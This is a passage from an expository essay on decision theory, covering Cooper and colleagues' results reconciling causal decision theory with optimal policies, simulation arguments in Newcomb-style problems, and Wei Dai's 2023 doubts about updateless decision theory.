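Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases in which nobody simulates the agent. Other parts of the world may depend on her policy through any function F. For example, F(p) could be another agent's probability of cooperating when hers is p. If F is a polynomial of a certain kind, she can treat the other agent as if he ran several simulations of her. In one example, he behaves as if he had simulated her three times and usually did what the majority of the simulations did. If F is only continuous, a series of such models approaches the right answer. If F is differentiable, the agent can assign the probabilities without a model of simulations. In each case, the policies that causal decision theory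 allows include the best one, or come arbitrarily close to it.

The word "include" matters because a causal agent may have no reason to follow the best policy, even when she has no reason to depart from it. Commenters on *Operationalizing FDT* discuss a version of its three-copy problem in which the agent gets $5 if at least two copies press a button, and each press costs $1. If the copies can randomize separately, the best policy is to press with a probability of about 0.887, which yields $2.16 on average. A causal agent who expects the other two copies to follow this policy also gets $2.16 on average, whatever she does.

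The results also have limits. The agent must be able to randomize, which a deterministic A can't do. If F is discontinuous, then in some cases no reasonable way of assigning the probabilities makes causal theory compatible with the best policy. If the predictor simulates nothing, the agent has to suppose that she might "be" a prediction merely because it matches what she does. Cooper and colleagues suggest that functional similarity could justify this, but a causal theorist who accepts that concedes much of what functional decision theorists wanted.

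The simulation argument does show that A's choice may still affect whether the real box contains the million, even after A has seen it there. Suppose a perfect predictor predicts A's choice by simulating A seeing two full boxes. If A would take both, she leaves the real box empty, and only the simulation ever sees a full one. So if A sees the million and expects to take both boxes, it should conclude that it is the simulation. In that case, leaving the $1,000 would cause her to fill the real box. As before, the argument works only if the simulation cares about what the real A gets.

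### Dai's later doubts

Wei Dai (2023) writes in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he is not sure updateless decision theory is even on the right track. It seemed a clear advance at first because it dealt with several puzzles at once. He now thinks it mainly exposed further problems, and he knows of no definitive solution to any of them.

The utility function in Dai's theory ranks the ways whole world programs might run, so it does not allow for selfishness, in the sense of a special concern for "me". People do seem to have such a concern, and if someone were copied, each copy would probably favour itself.

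Another bears on the argument from utility. Imagine a population in which 90% of agents are updateless and the rest follow causal decision theory. Nobody can tell who is who, and random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs of the twin dilemma. The updateless agents cooperate, since most of their partners will do the same, and the causal agents defect:

Updateless agents: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000

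Causal agents: 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000

In this population, parents should hope that their daughter follows causal decision theory. This conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory, because its followers get more of what they want. Some commenters see no serious difficulty, because you always benefit when others wrongly believe that your choice is linked to theirs. Dai worries that a causal agent in this population would not want to become updateless, which makes it harder to call updateless decision theory an improvement.

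The remaining problems Dai lists include how an agent without access to its own code, such as a person, could work out which other decisions are correlated with its own. Another is how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals so that they lead to reasonable decisions, the task he had assigned to the mathematical intuition in 2009.
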